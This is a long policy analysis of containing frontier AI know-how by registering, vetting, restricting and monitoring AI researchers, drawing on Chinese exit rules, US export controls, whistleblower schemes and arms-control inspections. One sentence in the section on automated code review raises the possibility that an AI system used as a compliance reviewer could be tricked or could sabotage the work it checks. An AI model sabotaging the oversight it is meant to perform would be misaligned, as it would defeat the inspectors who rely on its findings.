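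The United States has moved towards vetting staff without licensing them. A June 2026 presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on securing their most advanced models. These partnerships could include "assisting with personnel vetting", as quoted in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

### Whom to list

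The register's cost depends mostly on how many people it lists. Scher and colleagues give estimates for several groups. The smallest comes from David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would let fewer than 150 people direct the very expensive computation behind a frontier model.

The leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, by one estimate. It starts from the 2,708 contributors whom six developers named for recent models, from 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. That total was rounded up generously because companies such as Anthropic and xAI do not publish comparable lists. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI, judging by the 8 million users that the model-sharing site Hugging Face had in April 2025 and the roughly 4.8 million students who have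 taken one popular online course.

To estimate the number of inspectors, we assume that one American and one Chinese inspector attend each interview, that each spends two working days on it, including preparation and the report, and that each works 200 days a year. An inspector can then take part in 100 interviews a year. Because each interview needs two inspectors, the agency needs one inspector for every 50 interviews a year. The table assumes that the agency interviews the most important people more often, and puts the largest group at 20 million.

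| Group | People | Interviews per person each year | Interviews each year | Inspectors | Whom the list would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| people trusted to lead a frontier run | 150 | 4 | 600 | 12 | most engineers, and rising researchers |
| technical staff at leading companies | 5,000 | 2 | 10,000 | 200 | academics, small laboratories, former staff |
| attendees of top conferences | 70,000 | 1 | 70,000 | 1,400 | engineers who never attend |
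| people with basic skill | 20 million | 1 | 20 million | 400,000 | newcomers from other fields |

Twelve inspectors could get to know 150 people well. But Luan was estimating how many people could direct a very expensive run, and many more can find a compact recipe for improving small models. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A graduate student with access to such a cluster could discover a recipe without appearing on either of the two shorter lists.

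The longest list would need about ten times as many inspectors as the FBI has employees. Even the 70,000 attendees would be hard to cover, because inspectors have to understand the work and would come from the same small pool as the researchers. Interviewing every attendee each year would take 1,400 inspectors, equal to more than a quarter of the technical staff at the leading companies. Interviewing a random one in twenty each year would take only 70 inspectors, but attendees would then be interviewed once every twenty years on average.

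Monitoring 5,000 people looks manageable. Interviewing each of them twice a year would take 200 inspectors, a large number but not an absurd one, given that the International Atomic Energy Agency has roughly 300. But 5,000 is probably too low by now, since it rests on lists from 2024 and 2025, and Scher's later paper gives tens of thousands as its overall estimate. At 20,000 people, the agency would need 800 inspectors.

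Listing people by experience would work better than listing them by employer. The law could cover everyone who in the past three years had access to the unpublished training recipe of a frontier model, or who worked on a training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. This would include former staff and leave out many employees who know nothing sensitive. The agency could then build the register in this order:

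1. Order companies to hand over the names, using their access logs, payrolls and contributor lists.
2. Write to each person with the reason for the listing, the restrictions that apply and a way to appeal.
3. Interview everyone once, which would take 200 inspectors six months for 5,000 people.
4. Require notice of each new job, and start paying stipends to those who qualify.
5. License people whom the sanctioned project hires or whose controlled research the agency approves.
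6. Remove people after a fixed period unless they know something that is still secret and valuable.

The agency would have to move quickly through the early steps, because people who learned that a register was coming might leave before they were registered. Small laboratories would remain a problem at every step. The agency could reach some of them by inviting voluntary declarations, and would otherwise depend on its contacts in the field.

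### Pathogens, warheads and reactors

Three American schemes already control who may do dangerous work. Since 2003 anyone who handles anthrax, Ebola or other organisms on a federal list has needed a security risk assessment, in which the FBI checks the person against criminal, immigration and other records. The legal grounds for refusal include a felony charge, illegal drug use, and citizenship of a country that the United States considers a sponsor of terrorism. Approval lasts at most three years.

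The military's Personnel Reliability Program began in the 1960s and covers people who handle, guard or control nuclear weapons. Commanders screen them first, and supervisors and doctors then watch for drinking, drug use, debt or emotional trouble and can take them off duty. Reactor operators instead need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for their particular plant. To get one, they must pass a written exam, a medical check and a test that includes a simulator. The licence lasts six years.

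| Scheme | People covered | Refusals or removals |
|---|---|---|
| pathogen risk assessments | roughly 10,000 around 2010 | under 1 per cent of applicants |
| Personnel Reliability Program | about 120,000 in 1975, 66,000 in 1990 | about 4 per cent removed in 1975, 3 per cent in 1990 |
| reactor operators | roughly 4,000 | about one candidate in ten fails |

The pathogen scheme is the right size for a register of AI researchers and the easiest to copy, but its records check catches only people who already have a record. Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher, kept his access until late 2007, and the FBI concluded the next year that he had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The reliability programme removes several times as many people as the pathogen scheme because colleagues and supervisors see participants every day. Nobody would watch a former AI researcher this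 closely, and an interview twice a year is a poor replacement.

All three schemes control access to something physical. A reactor operator's licence expires when the operator stops working for the company that runs the plant, because someone outside the control room cannot misuse the controls. An AI researcher who resigns still knows the training recipe, so a register would have to keep tracking people after they left their jobs.

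Refusing someone a licence therefore creates a risk that the older schemes could mostly ignore. If the sanctioned project employed 1,000 researchers and removed 3 or 4 per cent of them each year, 30 to 40 people who knew its newest methods would leave, many of them angry. The project could move such people to less sensitive work at the same pay, and dismiss only those who had broken the rules. Registration should not require passing any test, since the agency most needs to keep in touch with the people its inspectors trust least.

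### Flight, leaks, deterrence and abuse

Researchers may leave for a country outside the regime. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, defending the draft treaty, accepts that a few such researchers could make a foreign programme disproportionately more capable. It replies that the country would lack advanced chips, that treaty members would ban their citizens from assisting forbidden research anywhere, and that researchers who did so abroad would risk arrest. It also proposes that governments discourage people with sensitive knowledge from visiting hostile states and offer former developers paid work in safer research, which would make them more expensive for a foreign state to recruit.

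The reply about chips is convincing for the largest training runs but weaker for compact recipes, which need few chips. The threat of arrest deters only people who expect to travel or come home. China already restricts the foreign travel of some AI researchers, but few democracies could easily do the same.

The strength of the objection depends mainly on which countries join. If the United States and China both did, emigrants would have few places to go that could use frontier skills. If the United States acted alone, many of its researchers could lawfully return to their own countries, since well over half of those at one leading laboratory were born abroad. A country that introduces a register before its main rival does may lose the people the register was meant to cover.

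A register would also be useful to a foreign recruiter or spy. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A register with interview notes would show who knew which method, who had debts, and who was unhappy. That would reveal much more than the names, which are partly public, since OpenAI itself listed 470 contributors to GPT-5. The agency could reduce the damage from a theft by storing names separately from notes and deleting outdated notes.

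The MIRI draft makes this harder. Article IX calls for keeping as much sensitive information confidential as possible, but Article X requires the treaty's technical body to pass everything it receives to both Washington and Beijing, so each government could use it to identify the other's researchers. Officials could also use interviews to recruit researchers or learn the methods they were supposed to contain. An observer from the researcher's own government would limit this only if the observer understood the technical questions.

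Some students may avoid a field that puts them on a government list. The best comparison comes from the pathogen rules. In 2010 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the rules took effect. The number of authors, including newcomers, had grown, probably because the government had also increased funding sharply after the 2001 attacks. But authors left the field faster than before, and each paper cost two to five times as much in federal grants. An AI regime would be designed to deter people from frontier work outside the project, so the harm would come from losing safety researchers and people working on harmless applications. Listing only people with access to secret recipes would spare most of them.

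Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would create some "pathways for authoritarian risk". A government that can withdraw a licence can end a critic's career without charging them with anything. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission stripped J. Robert Oppenheimer of his security clearance after he opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. It would help to require written reasons, a right of appeal to judges outside the government running the project, and a date on which the register expires unless legislators renew it. A hearing alone would not be enough. Oppenheimer lost after a hearing of more than three weeks, during which the FBI listened to his conversations with his lawyers. The Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

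## Limits on researchers' travel and jobs already in force

No government keeps a register of AI researchers like the one MIRI proposes, but China and the United States already control where some of them may travel or what they may work on. China mostly restricts its own citizens, who could take know-how abroad, while the United States mostly restricts foreigners, who could learn it inside the country. Employers in both countries add their own limits.

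### Travel approval in China

The first reports concerned DeepSeek, where some staff had to hand in their passports, according to a March 2025 article in The Information, an American technology news site. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026) cites a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States, but had not forbidden them to go.

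China used such methods before it applied them to private AI firms. State-owned companies hold their senior executives' passports, and nuclear scientists and prominent academics have faced travel restrictions for years. *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China* (Song, 2022) lists control over access to passports as one of three ways the state regulates departures.

Meta bought Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore, for $2 billion. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China while they investigated the sale. China blocked the purchase in April and told Meta to unwind it, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The authorities could still restrict the founders' travel after the company moved because they were Chinese citizens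 and still visited China.

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by ThePrint, on a broader scheme that required some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before any trip abroad. Previously, some engineers had only had to report their plans. Officials chose people for their importance to the country, not just for their rank or employer, so the resulting list is close to the experience-based one that would suit a register.

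The evidence for this scheme comes from anonymous sources. Reuters' *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) noted that the agency could not immediately verify the report, and neither the ministry nor the companies answered Bloomberg's questions. Accounts also differ on how the scheme works. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that researchers surrender their passports to their employers, whereas Bloomberg mentions only approval. The difference matters to researchers because an employer that holds a passport can stop a trip by not returning it.

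On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Two people told Bloomberg that officials had already informed several specialists, and the government planned to lengthen the list over time, according to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни* (2026). A Taiwanese summary, *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), stresses that this was not a blanket ban and that it was not known whether it covered every listed person's family. The family rule may be more effective for containment than it looks, because a researcher who attends a conference in Europe while their family has to stay behind has a strong reason to come home.

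### Decree No. 841

China's published law is narrower. In July 2026 the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued Decree No. 841, which took effect on 15 September. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), gives three grounds for an exit ban, an official order that stops a person from leaving the country.

| What the citizen has done | Who decides | Length of the ban |
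|---|---|---|
| served administrative detention for crossing the border illegally or obtaining travel documents by fraud | immigration authorities | six months to three years after the penalty |
| broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | a State Council department, or the home province after checks | six months to three years after returning |
| broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | the commerce ministry and other State Council departments | none stated |

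The third ground is the one that could apply to an AI researcher. Officials must find a violation, but because the wording is "may endanger", they don't have to prove any harm. The official explanation, published in translation by Zhitongcaijing (2026), describes people who leave and then illegally transfer technology abroad. According to *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026), this is the only ground with no time limit.

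Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, conclude that the decree does not let officials keep anyone in the country solely because of their occupation or employer, since Article 4 requires a violation. The decree does not say this explicitly. An older law also weakens the protection. Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, lets State Council departments impose an exit ban on any citizen who may endanger national security and interests, and it does not require a violation. The Manus founders' ban came before the decree, so it probably rested on that clause. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note by a Japanese export-control organisation, treats the decree as a clearer legal basis for such bans.

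Under Article 6, officials must give the person written notice of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to seek redress. The Chinese version of Song and Guan's commentary, *841 号令深度解读* (2026), lists two ways, an administrative review and a lawsuit, both with deadlines. But officials may withhold the notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, and a case about AI know-how would nearly always involve national security. A researcher might then learn of the ban only at the airport, with no stated reasons to challenge.

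The decree also lets border officials demand documents and electronic data to check why someone is travelling. Song and Guan advise companies to sort their staff by sensitivity and to review, before each trip, what a traveller will disclose. They warn that an oral explanation or remote access to files may count as exporting technology. Companies that follow this advice will do much of the government's screening, which is necessary because people crossed China's borders more than 697 million times in 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026).

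According to Song and Guan, the decree creates no new approval scheme for departures and does not automatically extend restrictions to relatives who apply for status abroad. Travel approvals for AI staff must therefore rest on the older clause, on unpublished government instructions, or on pressure from employers. Article 4 is public, but researchers cannot check whether they are on the list.

It is too early to know how officials will use the decree. Hamamoto (2026), in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, found no implementing rules or reported cases by 6 November. Hamamoto's company sells export-control software, so it has an interest in the subject, but no other account names a case either. ABC News reported that the internet regulator told the public the decree targeted illegal activity, not ordinary travellers.

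### Deemed exports in the United States

When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, American export rules treat the release as an export to that person's country. Officials call this a deemed export, and a spoken briefing is enough to count as one. According to Hamamoto, the rule exempts permanent residents, certain protected people, and fundamental research, which is roughly work that the researchers mean to publish.

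A company that hires foreigners for controlled work usually writes a technology control plan that sets out who may see what. Some jobs still need a government licence, and each application covers one person. According to Just Security, the employee must stay away from the controlled work while officials decide. Nationals of some partner countries can use exceptions, but these exclude Chinese nationals, who are the largest group of foreign-trained elite AI researchers. The policy is to refuse Chinese nationals licences for military technical data.

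The rule would contain algorithmic know-how only if the government added it to its control lists. At present, the companies worry mainly about what their models produce. Testing whether an unreleased model can help design a chemical weapon, for example, could release controlled information to the tester. A secret recipe for training a small model carries no such risk, so a foreign employee may usually learn it without a licence. An exclusive regime would have to list training methods by name, and officials would then have the same difficulty drawing boundaries as reviewers of papers.

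The deemed-export rule also does not cover Americans. The closest existing rule to a ban on taking a job abroad dates from October 2022, when the Commerce Department required US citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Several Chinese companies quickly took American staff off the work. A similar rule for AI training would be simple to write but harder to enforce, because a researcher can advise a foreign laboratory by video call.

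### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere, access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. Its own foreign employees lost access too. After two weeks of negotiation, the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

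The letter concerned access to finished models, but it also interrupted research because a developer's staff use their newest models for much of their work. A permanent rule of this kind would have barred many researchers at a leading laboratory from using their own company's models. The reversal applied only to the two models, and Just Security warns that the government could restrict any company's next model in the same way.

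The Information reported that members of the administration had suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, and that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June. The companies object mainly to the number of researchers a ban would exclude. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Excluding foreign employees would keep know-how within a smaller group, but those excluded would already know the earlier methods and would have a reason to take them elsewhere.

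### Vetting and visas

The June memorandum on vetting staff, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, took a softer approach than the letter, which followed about a week later. Just Security proposes that companies grade the checks by access:

- Most employees would get only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- People who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would answer questions about travel, contacts and money in countries of concern.
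- The few who could move model weights or switch off safeguards would go through something like a security clearance, with repeated checks.

These tiers are based on access to models, so the sanctioned project would need another tier for people who know its recipes. California law makes vetting them harder, because an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the scope of the investigation and let the person request the report. One witness told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, since employers don't want to give the file to a suspected agent. If federal agencies investigated instead, they could keep the file and give the company only a recommendation, but the employee would have less chance to correct a mistake.

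Visa policy has also become stricter. A 2020 proclamation barred entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. A September 2025 proclamation imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, for applicants abroad. The fee is small compared with a leading researcher's pay, but large for a university or a new company. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that the administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers.

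China is recruiting foreign scientists while making it harder for its own to leave. On 1 October 2025 it introduced the K visa for young science and technology professionals, which has easier terms for entry and length of stay than its other visas, according to *China to Launch New Type of Visa for Young Science, Technology Professionals* (2025).

Excluding a foreign scientist can give his knowledge to a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his American security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist links. Officials then stopped him from leaving for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. His information aged but he kept his skill, and after returning to China in 1955 he led its missile programme.

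### Non-competes, paid leave and lawsuits

Companies try to slow departures with non-compete clauses, which bar employees from working for a competitor for some time after they leave. Chinese law allows these clauses for senior and technical staff for up to two years, if the employer pays monthly compensation. British courts enforce them if they are reasonable. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was holding some of its London staff to clauses of six months to a year, while continuing to pay them.

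Six months to a year fits the earlier estimate that most compact recipes stay secret for only months. Paying researchers to sit out that long would also be cheap by the standards of an exclusive regime. If a tenth of 5,000 researchers left each year and sat out six months at an average of $1 million a year, this would cost $250 million, a quarter of the cost of the modest stipends for all 5,000. But a contract binds only people whom a court can reach, so it would do little to deter a researcher from joining a foreign state's programme.

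California, where most leading American AI companies have their headquarters, refuses to enforce non-competes against employees. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban them nationally in 2024, but a court in Texas blocked the rule and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. Differences between states let economists study the effects of these clauses. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer, 2006) found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. Other Californian clusters had similar rates, which suggests that the law plays a part. Outside the computer industry, Californians changed employers no more often than anyone else, so the law cannot be the whole explanation.

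Michigan provides a better test because its legislature made non-competes enforceable in 1985, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) compared inventors there with those in states that still did not enforce the clauses, and found that Michigan's inventors became less likely to change employers, especially if they were narrow specialists. A later study by Marx, Fleming and Jasjit Singh found that enforcement also drove inventors out of the state, especially those whose work had the most influence. A country that tightens its rules alone may therefore keep most of its researchers in place but lose the ones it most wants to retain.

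Californian companies rely on trade-secret suits instead. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. The order depended on the alleged copying. Californian courts, unlike those in some other states, do not accept the argument that a person knows so much that he would inevitably use it in the new job. A researcher who takes only what he remembers is therefore hard to sue. Criminal cases such as Linwei Ding's have the same weakness and also come later.

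### What has changed so far

Most evidence on researchers' movements predates the controls. The Straits Times reports that in 2025 there were thirty Chinese AI researchers in the United States for every one in China who had "made the opposite journey". The ratio measures where researchers were, not how many moved that year, so it cannot show a recent change. The Carnegie Endowment tracked 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. Few had gone home despite years of worsening relations, but nobody yet knows whether the 2026 restrictions will change that.

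The flow of researchers from China to the United States may matter less than it did, because Chinese companies increasingly train their own people. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, examined the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers in 2025 and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Exit controls keep their know-how at home, but also prevent visits through which Chinese laboratories learn from others. The analyst Li, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), expects elite researchers to keep moving but students and mid-career engineers to move less, which would stop the spread of tacit knowledge.

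Bloomberg's reporters expect early departures as a side effect, because an engineer with international ambitions may emigrate before becoming important enough to list. No published figures confirm this, and it would be hard to detect, because someone who leaves at 24 to avoid future restrictions looks the same in the records as any other graduate student. The Chinese government has not disclosed how many people need approval or how many requests it refuses. Conference papers, the usual source for tracking researchers, show a move only after the person publishes from a new institution, often a year or more later, and a researcher who joins a secret programme may never publish again.

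## Checking whether researchers are working in secret

A register cannot show whether someone on it has joined a secret programme, so inspectors would need other methods. Scher (2026) lists 28 that governments could use to verify limits on AI research. The paper takes MIRI's proposed halt as its model, but an exclusive regime could use the same methods on everyone outside the sanctioned project.

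Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with good security and hidden data centres. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek would be highly skilled, but well known to inspectors and generally law-abiding. A rogue academic or small group might continue research out of conviction, but would probably make slow progress without an entirely new approach. Inspectors would only have to judge what an established company is doing, but they would first have to find out that a secret government project exists.

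The 28 mechanisms fall into four groups according to what they target.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| covert projects | 8 | whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants |
| declared high-risk organisations | 12 | automated code review, auditors, signed attestations |
| declared chips | 5 | review of training runs, monitoring of what models are used for |
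| spread of know-how and models | 3 | securing algorithms and data |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects, because governments already know how to use both. For declared companies, Scher prefers software that scans everything and flags only suspicious material for a person to review. Scher also values reviews of training runs, since a covert project may want to use a large monitored cluster to scale up what it has discovered. These ratings are informal judgements of cost and benefit. No mechanism on Scher's list deals reliably with a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

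### Whistleblowers and spies

A whistleblower scheme gives insiders a safe way to report a violation and a reason to do it. Scher suggests secure, anonymous channels, financial rewards, and asylum for informants and their families. The rewards are modelled on a scheme run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects when their tips lead to penalties of more than $1 million. The SEC's scheme has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, an American AI policy institute, credits it with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties.

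Most tips do not lead to a successful case. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency received about 27,000 tips that year, some 12,000 of them from two people, and paid $60 million to 48 informants. Awards usually follow tips from earlier years, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the agency receives hundreds of tips for each one it rewards. An AI agency would need technically skilled staff to sort the tips it received.

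Rewards based on fines would work poorly for AI research. A foreign government would pay no fine for its secret project, so the informant would get nothing. If a university group paid a fine of $100,000, the informant would get at most $30,000, which is little for someone risking a career. A fixed reward would work better. Even $10 million for each confirmed secret project would be cheap compared with the $1 billion a year that modest stipends for 5,000 researchers would cost.

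The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would create a similar scheme for AI chips, paying 10 to 30 per cent of fines to people who report export violations. It would accept reports from anonymous informants and from non-U.S. citizens. Employees dismissed for reporting could sue for reinstatement and double back pay. The bill had passed the Senate and was pending in the House in June 2026, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). The bill does not cover research, but a report of hidden chips could lead inspectors to the people using them.

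AI employees who speak out have had little protection so far. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. American laws mostly protect private employees who report particular kinds of lawbreaking, but many AI dangers break no law. A bill that Senator Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger. California's SB 53 protects safety disclosures only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

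An exclusive regime would close part of this gap, because frontier research outside the sanctioned project would itself be a crime, but the law would still have to protect the people who reported it. Grassley's broader standard would matter most inside the sanctioned project, where staff might see a danger that broke no rule. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out contractors who test frontier models, and they would be some of the best witnesses.

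Insiders have exposed secret state programmes, but sometimes only after many years. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet institute director, defected to Britain and described Biopreparat, an organisation that developed biological weapons under cover of civilian work. Biopreparat had by then existed for about fifteen years, although the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1972 banning such weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the effort was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

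The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme after learning what Pasechnik had revealed. Internal papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that Soviet leaders decided to keep hiding it. The foreign minister's notes for a meeting with his American counterpart in August 1990 included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." British and American experts made their first visits in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. An informant can tell other governments where to look, but those governments still need a way to make the violator stop.

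A whistleblower channel is the least intrusive mechanism, since the agency does not have to watch anybody. Its main drawback is mistrust between colleagues. Intelligence gathering is far more intrusive, because agencies would intercept messages, track payments for chips and staff, and watch people without their knowledge. In arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START, both sides accepted some intelligence gathering by promising not to interfere with each other's satellites and sensors. But the CIA's forecast of the first Soviet bomb was wrong by several years, and Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes. Only chips and data centres leave much physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips.

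### Interviews

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher proposes that inspectors ask high-risk researchers whether they have done banned work since the restrictions began. The best-known trial of this method was in Iraq before the 2003 invasion. A United Nations commission under Hans Blix was looking for chemical and biological weapons, and wanted to talk to Iraqi scientists without officials present.

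By 28 January the commission had requested private interviews with 16 people and held none, according to a statement published by the IAEA (2003). The two most recent candidates had both insisted on a witness, and one had arrived with an Iraqi official. By 7 March the commission had asked 38 people, and 10 had accepted its terms, according to a CNN (2003) transcript of Blix's report to the Security Council. Blix said it was hard to rule out undue influence anywhere inside Iraq and planned to ask for interviews abroad.

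The International Atomic Energy Agency had a list of 430 key technical staff from Iraq's past nuclear programme, much like a register. It interviewed 17 people, and only two agreed to talk alone and without a tape recorder. Even so, the agency reported that most of the interviews had significantly helped its understanding, according to the Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the war.

After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq no longer had the weapons stocks that Washington had alleged. The scientists who would not talk alone were therefore probably afraid of their own government rather than hiding weapons. An inspector who treated their refusal as a sign of guilt would have been wrong about most of them.

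This experience counts against one of the safeguards in MIRI's draft treaty, which lets a representative of the researcher's government attend each interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect a company researcher from a bullying foreign inspector. But a researcher on a secret state project would have to answer in front of a representative of the state running it. An independent lawyer chosen by the researcher could give much of the same protection without frightening them.

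### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection at any site in another member's territory, and the other member may not refuse. No member has used this right since the convention took effect in 1997, though the United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention. A government that demanded an inspection and found nothing would look foolish and might face a demand in return. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches for banned AI research. That might make requests look less like political attacks.

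Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search of their records could uncover secret work. But it would also expose trade secrets and private messages, most of them unrelated to banned research.

Inspectors can prove that a violation took place much more easily than they can prove that none did. In Iraq, weapons inspectors carried out 750 inspections at 550 sites in about four months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. They found no large hidden stocks, but this did not persuade the governments that went to war.

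Inspectors in Syria arrived too late even though insiders had told them what to look for. In August 2025, experts from the fallen Assad government's chemical weapons programme told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) of the OPCW, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, explains that the visit had to wait until the area was safe. The OPCW had asked the new Syrian authorities, who were cooperating, to keep the cylinders where they were, but when the inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

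Of the 26 gaps that inspectors have found in Syria's chemical weapons declarations since 2014, 19 were still open in March 2026. They are still making discoveries, including dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets reported in AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Samples from the sites can show traces of nerve agents years later. An AI experiment leaves only records, so inspecting quickly would matter even more.

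### Auditors, code review and signed statements

Inspectors could watch declared companies continuously, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. Those inspectors have not caught everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, damage that had built up over years while government inspectors worked on the site. Secret AI research would be harder to notice than corrosion, and auditors looking for it would see nearly all of a company's secrets.

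Automated code review would limit what people see of a company's work. An AI system would screen the company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only findings that matter for compliance, such as a new training algorithm. Companies already use similar tools to find bugs and security flaws, but none has a record of detecting banned research. Scher identifies two difficulties. Outside inspectors must be able to confirm that the review covers the right code every time. They must also be sure that the reviewing system is competent, hard to trick and not sabotaging the work.

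The software's false alarm rate would determine how much privacy it saved. Suppose 1,000 engineers each submit 20 changes a week for 50 weeks, or a million a year. If the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, inspectors must read 1,000 innocent changes, about four every working day. If it wrongly flags one in a hundred, they must read forty a day, and the company's secrets are not much safer than with auditors. The software would also have to read documents in which researchers complain about their managers or discuss their health. Scher also considers monitoring software on researchers' work devices, which would intrude even more.

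Signed statements would cost the least. Every few months, at least five employees from different divisions would declare that their company was doing no banned research and planned none. The precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, which made American chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. The first chief executive to stand trial under it, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in accounting fraud there.

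Scher thinks such statements would be useless against a highly competent adversary. They should still work on ordinary employees, who may be willing to keep quiet about a violation but not to sign a lie that could send them to prison. People can also sign a false statement believing it is true. Hoffman's Soviet papers show officials misleading one another, and even Gorbachev, about biological weapons, so a signature from someone who doesn't know about the secret work proves little.

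### Reviewing training runs for unfamiliar methods

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some important methods help only at large scale. A group that has made a discovery on a few hidden chips will therefore often want a big cluster to test or use it. Under most plausible versions of the regime, inspectors would already be monitoring all the largest clusters. Scher would require anyone training a model on these clusters to submit the code. A mostly automated review would check that every method was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI.

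This check has no close precedent, so it has no track record. It would miss small experiments and any training in a secret data centre. But it would make a discovery less useful to whoever made it illegally. It would intrude little on a hospital that trains a standard model, because the reviewer would recognise the method and approve it.

Under an exclusive regime, a reviewer would also have to know the sanctioned project's training recipes to recognise when an outsider had trained a model with a stolen one. The review system would then hold a catalogue of the project's best secrets, which foreign intelligence services would want to steal. The project could reduce this risk by running the comparison on its own guarded computers and telling inspectors only whether it had found a match.

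### Lie detectors and the arithmetic of rare offences

Polygraphs measure heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. The CIA and the National Security Agency use them to screen their staff, and Scher lists them as a possible addition to interviews, but their record is poor. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

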